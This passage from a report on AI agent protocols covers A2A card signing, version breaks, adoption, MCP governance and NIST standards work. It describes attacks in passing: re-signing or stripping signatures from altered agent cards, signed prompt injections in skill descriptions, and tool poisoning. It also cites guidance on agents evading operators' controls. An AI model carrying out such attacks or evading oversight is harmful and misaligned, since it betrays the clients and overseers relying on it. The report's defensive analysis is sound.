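However, the attacker can sign the altered card with their own key. A card may include a link for downloading the public key, and the attacker can point this link to their own key. A client that uses the link will then find the signature valid. To detect the fraud, the client needs an independent way to know which key belongs to Example Geo Services.

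The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) described signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". A signature verifies identity only once the client has connected the key to a particular company. Even then, the company may be dishonest, or its agent may be careless or misaligned. A provider can also put a prompt injection in a skill description and sign it with the rest of the card. Ghumare advises clients to check the signature first and then decide separately whether to give that organization any work.

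Signatures also add less when a client fetches a card directly from the company's own website, because HTTPS already protects the card in transit. They are more useful when the card comes through a third party, such as Google's Gemini Enterprise platform, which stores its own copy of an agent's card when a company registers the agent.

### Whether anyone has to sign or check

Version 1.0 makes signing cards optional ("MAY") and recommends ("SHOULD") that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes signing and verification as separate settings that developers have to turn on.

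An attacker can easily get around this protection by changing the address and deleting the card's signatures, because the signature doesn't cover the part of the card that holds them. The sample code in *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* checks a card only if it has at least one signature, so a client that copied this code would reject an altered card that still had its signatures but accept the same card without them. The Python SDK's checking function reports an error when there is no signature, but developers have to call it.

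A client that requires signed cards also loses access to every agent that hasn't signed its card. If an assistant uses 20 agents and only 5 sign, requiring signatures cuts it off from the other 15. Agent providers gain little from signing if few clients check, the same problem that has slowed adoption of DNSSEC. If A2A grows quickly while most cards are unsigned, lock-in is more likely to appear in card signing than in A2A's login rules.

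A client can reduce the problem on its own by recording which providers have signed their cards before and refusing unsigned cards from them, much as browsers record which websites require HTTPS. A large company could also require its suppliers to sign their cards.

### The break between versions 0.3 and 1.0

Version 0.3 had already moved the agent card to a new address. Version 1.0, released on 12 March 2026, changed the format of almost every message. In version 0.3, a greeting from the client had the role `user` and one part, labelled `"kind": "text"`. Version 1.0 changed the role to `ROLE_USER` and removed the label, because the name of the field that contains the part identifies it as text. The agent's main address also moved within the card, so an old client can't find it.

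Most of these changes made the format more consistent and had little to do with security. But the maintainers also removed two old OAuth methods from the login options a card can list. One could leak tokens through browser history, and the other required users to give their password to the client. Security specialists had advised against both before A2A existed, so A2A could have launched without them, and removing them took less than a year.

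*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a hands-on guide on Google's developer forum, tested old and new versions of the Python SDK together.

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Works |
| 0.3 | 1.0, default settings | Fails, because the client can't read the card |
| 0.3 | 1.0, with compatibility mode | Works |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Works |
| 1.0 | 1.0, with or without compatibility mode | Works |

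The test agent only returned a greeting, so the results don't cover logins, files or long tasks. They do show that an operator who upgrades a server and does nothing else cuts off every old client. To keep those clients, the operator has to list a version 0.3 address in the card and turn on a setting. MCP's TypeScript and Go SDKs, by contrast, keep the old protocol by default.

A2A's default makes server operators more likely to retire the old version, because they have to choose to keep it. But new clients can still use old servers without any special setting, which is convenient and gives the operators of those servers one less reason to upgrade.

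Each address in a version 1.0 card has its own version number, so one agent can serve both old and new clients during the transition. The maintainers therefore didn't need a single changeover day like the ARPANET's. They still regarded some incompatibility as unavoidable, according to the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon (2026), a conference for agent developers.

The SDKs arrived at different times. Microsoft said in late April that its .NET packages were still previews, and the final 1.0 release of the JavaScript SDK came out on 22 July, more than four months after the specification. MCP's maintainers, by contrast, released four SDKs on the same day as their own breaking revision in July. The first test release of A2A's Java SDK for version 1.0 dropped support for 0.3. Quarkus, the project that announced the release, called this a deliberate decision to avoid carrying old patterns forward.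 A company with agents in several languages could therefore have had to support a mixture of versions for months.

Future changes should be less disruptive. Under A2A's deprecation policy, a field's old name stays available alongside its replacement until the next major version. Unlike MCP's twelve-month rule, the policy sets no minimum period, so how long an old convention lasts will depend on when the maintainers release version 2.0.

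### Supporters and users

A2A's promoters mostly measure its success by the number of organizations that support it. Surapaneni and colleagues counted more than 50 partners at launch, and the number had passed 100 by June 2025. The Linux Foundation reported more than 150 on 9 April 2026. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) gave the figure as "over 100 technology companies", perhaps because it left out consultancies or used an older count.

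Public support for A2A can involve very little commitment. In the launch announcement, many partners said they were excited about A2A or looked forward to working with it, and the software company DataStax said it would explore using it. The project's specification page on GitHub had about 25,000 stars by August 2026, but a star is a bookmark that takes one click.

*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives better evidence of use, though the foundation now hosts A2A and has an interest in its success. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also let customers run A2A agents on their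 cloud platforms, which makes A2A easy to adopt but doesn't show how many customers have done so.

The foundations' announcements describe production use of A2A in finance, insurance and supply chains, but they don't give the number of live agents or tasks exchanged. The evidence for MCP is far stronger, because it includes download figures and scans of public servers. A2A's installed base is probably much smaller than MCP's, but it's hard to be sure because many A2A agents may run inside company networks, where outside researchers can't see them.

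A small installed base would help explain why the maintainers could change the message format so thoroughly. Few programs had to be rewritten, and their developers knew they were using a draft. Early releases are meant to allow such changes. The change is therefore weak evidence of how easily A2A could break compatibility again, now that its maintainers have told companies that version 1.0 is stable enough to build on.

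The number of separate operators matters more here than the number of devices. A thousand small companies would each have to decide whether to move to a new version, whereas Huawei could move its assistant by itself even if millions of its phones used A2A. Developers of other apps would still have to update their agents, though, and phones that no longer receive updates would keep the old version.

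A2A also gained users by absorbing a competitor. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Developers can evidently give up an entire protocol while it is young, although the announcements don't give the number of programs that had to move. The merger lets developers fix a flaw once instead of in two protocols, but it also leaves them with one fewer alternative if A2A's maintainers are slow to fix it. Every new group that depends on A2A also makes the next incompatible version harder to introduce.

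## Who can change the protocols and what could speed adoption

The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both MCP and A2A since August 2026, but it doesn't write either specification. Eight people have the final say over MCP's text, but they cannot make server owners install a new version.

### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by posting a Specification Enhancement Proposal on GitHub. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this process in July 2025, taking the idea from the programming languages Python and Rust. The author then works with a sponsor from among the maintainers, who each look after part of the project, such as an SDK. If a working group covers the subject, its leads can close a proposal that doesn't fit their roadmap. Model Context Protocol rules require the leads to record their reasons, and the author can appeal.

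The appeal goes to six core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The Model Context Protocol governance page calls the lead role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common arrangement in open-source software. The leads are expected to explain their reasoning publicly. Seats belong to individuals and have no term limit, and none are reserved for companies. But all eight maintainers currently work for companies in the foundation's top membership tier, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

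Only the two leads can propose amendments to these rules, and an amendment then needs the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the leads' power when they conclude that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with those two people. Still, the leads can block a reform by declining to propose it, and they choose most of the people who would vote on it.

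### What the foundation controls

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Companies pay more for higher tiers of membership in the fund. The top tier consists of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the charter limits it to eight members.

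Each of the eight top-tier members appoints one person to the Governing Board, which handles the budget and considers new projects, and one to a Technical Committee, which oversees best practices. Second-tier members share a single board seat, and lower tiers have none.

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A needs a neutral home because its supporters include direct competitors, who will cooperate only if no single participant controls the protocol. No single company controls the foundation, but during its first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the limit on the number of top-tier members. Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation with two other Linux Foundation funds and found no such limit or veto in either.

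They also found that similar projects have ways to replace their leaders. Contributors to Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, elect a steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, a code library for building AI models, has a lead for life, as MCP does, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP's contributors and core maintainers have no equivalent power. The Technical Committee is also unlikely to provide much outside oversight, since one of MCP's lead maintainers chairs it.

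### How the Internet Engineering Task Force differs

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join one of its working groups. The computer scientist David Clark told one of its meetings in 1992, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." The chair of a working group judges when there is rough consensus, often by asking participants to hum, and must make sure that someone addresses the objections.

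Most IETF leaders serve two-year terms. A committee of ten contributors, drawn at random each year, appoints them. People can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. Twenty people who qualify can demand a recall, and a second randomly chosen committee can then remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

The IETF is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, though they officially do so as individuals. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of draft documents. Critics also say that a confrontational working style keeps non-profit organizations out. Bucknall and colleagues, who report all this, don't recommend copying the IETF exactly. Ordinary users have little say in either body. At the IETF, a few thousand specialists maintain infrastructure that billions of people use.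 The clearest difference between the two bodies is that IETF contributors can remove their leaders.

### Whether a small group moves faster

MCP's maintainers have moved quickly. McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer and core maintainer, writes in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the core maintainers met in December 2025 to plan the removal of sessions. They published the final revision less than eight months later. They also recommended Client ID Metadata Documents while the IETF still had only a draft.

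But the small group of MCP maintainers could move this fast partly because the IETF, a larger and slower group, had already debated some of the details. The maintainers took the issuer check and the metadata file for finding authorization servers from finished IETF standards.

A standards group's speed also depends on its rules, not only its size. The IETF let anyone take part and still moved faster than the committees behind OSI because it insisted on working software. MCP's test requirement for proposals is similar.

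A small group can also refuse a change quickly. When Anthropic turned down OX Security's proposals for how to start local servers, OX's researchers could publish their objections but had no vote. An IETF working group would have had to address those objections, though it might well have reached the same decision, since several other developers agreed with Anthropic.

The people most exposed to a bad decision may never have heard of MCP, such as the customers whose phone numbers were on one of the open servers in the May 2026 scan. Large companies have some influence because the maintainers want their business, and McCaffrey presents the July security changes as part of making MCP ready for them. Individuals have much less influence. Bucknall and colleagues point out that lead maintainers could favour their own employers' products or neglect a security feature their employers didn't want,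 but don't claim that this has happened.

Dissatisfied developers are free to copy the MCP specification and change it. But a copy would be of little use unless the hosts and servers that already support MCP supported it too, and the companies most able to back a rival already belong to the foundation.

Consulting everyone who bears a risk would slow down each decision, but a rule like PyTorch's for removing a lead wouldn't, because it would be used only in a serious dispute.

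### What could move deployed systems

The maintainers formally control only the specification and the official SDKs, and anything beyond that requires other people to act. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for agent risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of these can make agents secure on its own. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them.

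Several measures could provide such incentives or reduce the work involved. The last column uses the four levels of change: specification, SDKs, deployed systems and retirement of the old method.

| Lever | Who controls it | In use now? | Furthest level it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure SDK defaults | SDK developers | Partly | Deployed systems |
| Warnings or refusals by clients | Makers of major hosts, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | In narrow cases | Retirement |
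| Conformance tests | MCP's maintainers | Yes, for proposals and official SDKs | SDKs |
| Free scanning tools | Anyone | Scans happen, mostly for research | Deployed systems |
| Registry requirements | MCP's maintainers and owners of other catalogues | Little beyond moderation | Deployed systems |
| Purchasing rules | Governments and large companies | Apparently not by governments | Retirement, among suppliers |

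**SDK defaults.** SDK upgrades already deliver the new issuer checks, but requiring a login by default is harder because an SDK can't choose an authorization server for the developer. It could refuse to start a remote server until the developer sets up an authorization server or marks the remote server as public. This would mostly affect new servers, since existing ones keep their settings until someone upgrades them.

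**Client refusals.** A major host can put pressure on servers that nobody is upgrading. The server in the earlier adoption example has 100 clients. If requiring a login again brings a security gain of 4 for 20 of work, the operator gets only 100 + 4 − 20 = 84 by making the change, even if every client can log in, compared with 100 by leaving the server open.

Suppose a popular host that accounts for *r* of the clients refuses to connect to servers without a login. Leaving the server open is then worth 100 − *r*, so adding a login is the better choice once *r* is above 16. If a better SDK also reduces the work from 20 to 5, that threshold falls to 1. The two measures are therefore much more effective together.

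A host that refused to connect to open servers would also take a risk, because its users would lose tools and might move to a rival that still connected to everything. Refusing all open servers would be very disruptive today because so many live servers are open, some of them deliberately. Chrome began warning all users about HTTP only after such warnings had become rare.

Narrower refusals are more practical. Claude already requires the metadata file for logins, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers plan a similar rule for issuer names. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that SDKs could also warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, but someone would first have to verify servers.

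The maintainers score official SDKs against a public conformance suite, which gives SDK developers a reason to implement new rules promptly. But a server that accepts requests from anyone could presumably still pass, because authorization is optional.

Scanning a running server would reveal that it is open. Bucknall and colleagues propose free, automatic scanning and certification, which they compare to Let's Encrypt. The comparison is imperfect because Let's Encrypt gave websites the certificate they lacked, while a scan only shows an operator what is missing. The results might be most useful to hosts, which could base their warnings on them.

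The MCP registry, the project's official catalogue of public servers, relies on the community to report problems. Bucknall and colleagues found that its developers had put off scanning source code and countering tool poisoning until later versions. The developers could require remote servers to pass a basic security check before being listed. The check would have to cover every new release, since a server can turn malicious later, as the Postmark server did.

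Developers can still run servers without listing them, and if a registry is strict, some might turn to less careful catalogues, such as the marketplaces that accepted OX Security's test server without review. Registry requirements would have more effect if major hosts connected only to listed servers by default, but this would also give the registry's owners much more power over who can offer tools.

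**Purchasing rules.** A large customer can refuse to buy products that use an insecure method, as the US government did for its own websites when it required HTTPS. Companies can also act more directly through MCP's Enterprise Managed Authorization, which McCaffrey explains lets a company use its own login system to control which MCP servers its staff can use. The company could block any server that didn't meet its security rules without waiting for the maintainers or a government, but it couldn't control employees' personal accounts.

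### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be an obvious source of requirements for government buyers. It launched a programme for agents in February 2026 and has so far produced proposals and voluntary guidance, but no binding rules for MCP or A2A.

Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-developed standards, works with developers to remove barriers to shared protocols, and researches how agents can prove their identity. The National Science Foundation also funds security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols. The initiative therefore supports protocols like MCP instead of replacing them. Bucknall and colleagues welcome this approach because they think industry could overtake slower, formal standard-setting.

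The work on identity began with NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an organization should issue and cancel an agent's keys. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that NIST proposed to test answers in its laboratories with commercially available products and publish a practical guide.

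NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the laboratory project as "planned". MCP's maintainers had planned, tested and published their breaking revision in less time than had passed since NIST released the paper.

| NIST output | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed in March |
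| Concept paper on agent identity | February 2026 | Draft |
| Laboratory demonstration of agent identity | No date | Planned |
| Guidelines on protecting access tokens | September 2026 | Final, but not specific to agents |
| Practices for handling agent incidents | October 2026 | Published, voluntary |

NIST (2026) made the January request to inform voluntary guidelines on agent security. The token guidelines that NIST (2026) announced in September are relevant to MCP, because its remote servers use the same kind of token, but they are written for organizations in general. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) appeared in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

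NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers agents that get around their operators' controls without anyone instructing them to, mainly during training and testing. It recommends monitoring such agents, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. These practices address misaligned agents more directly than a login rule does, but they don't change what a protocol requires.

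The US government also had no unified system for establishing agents' identity across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026).

An agency could already adopt a basic purchasing rule that requires its suppliers to put a login on every remote MCP server that handles private data, using the OAuth rules in the current specification. The federal HTTPS requirement also relied on an existing standard, which the IETF had published more than a decade earlier.
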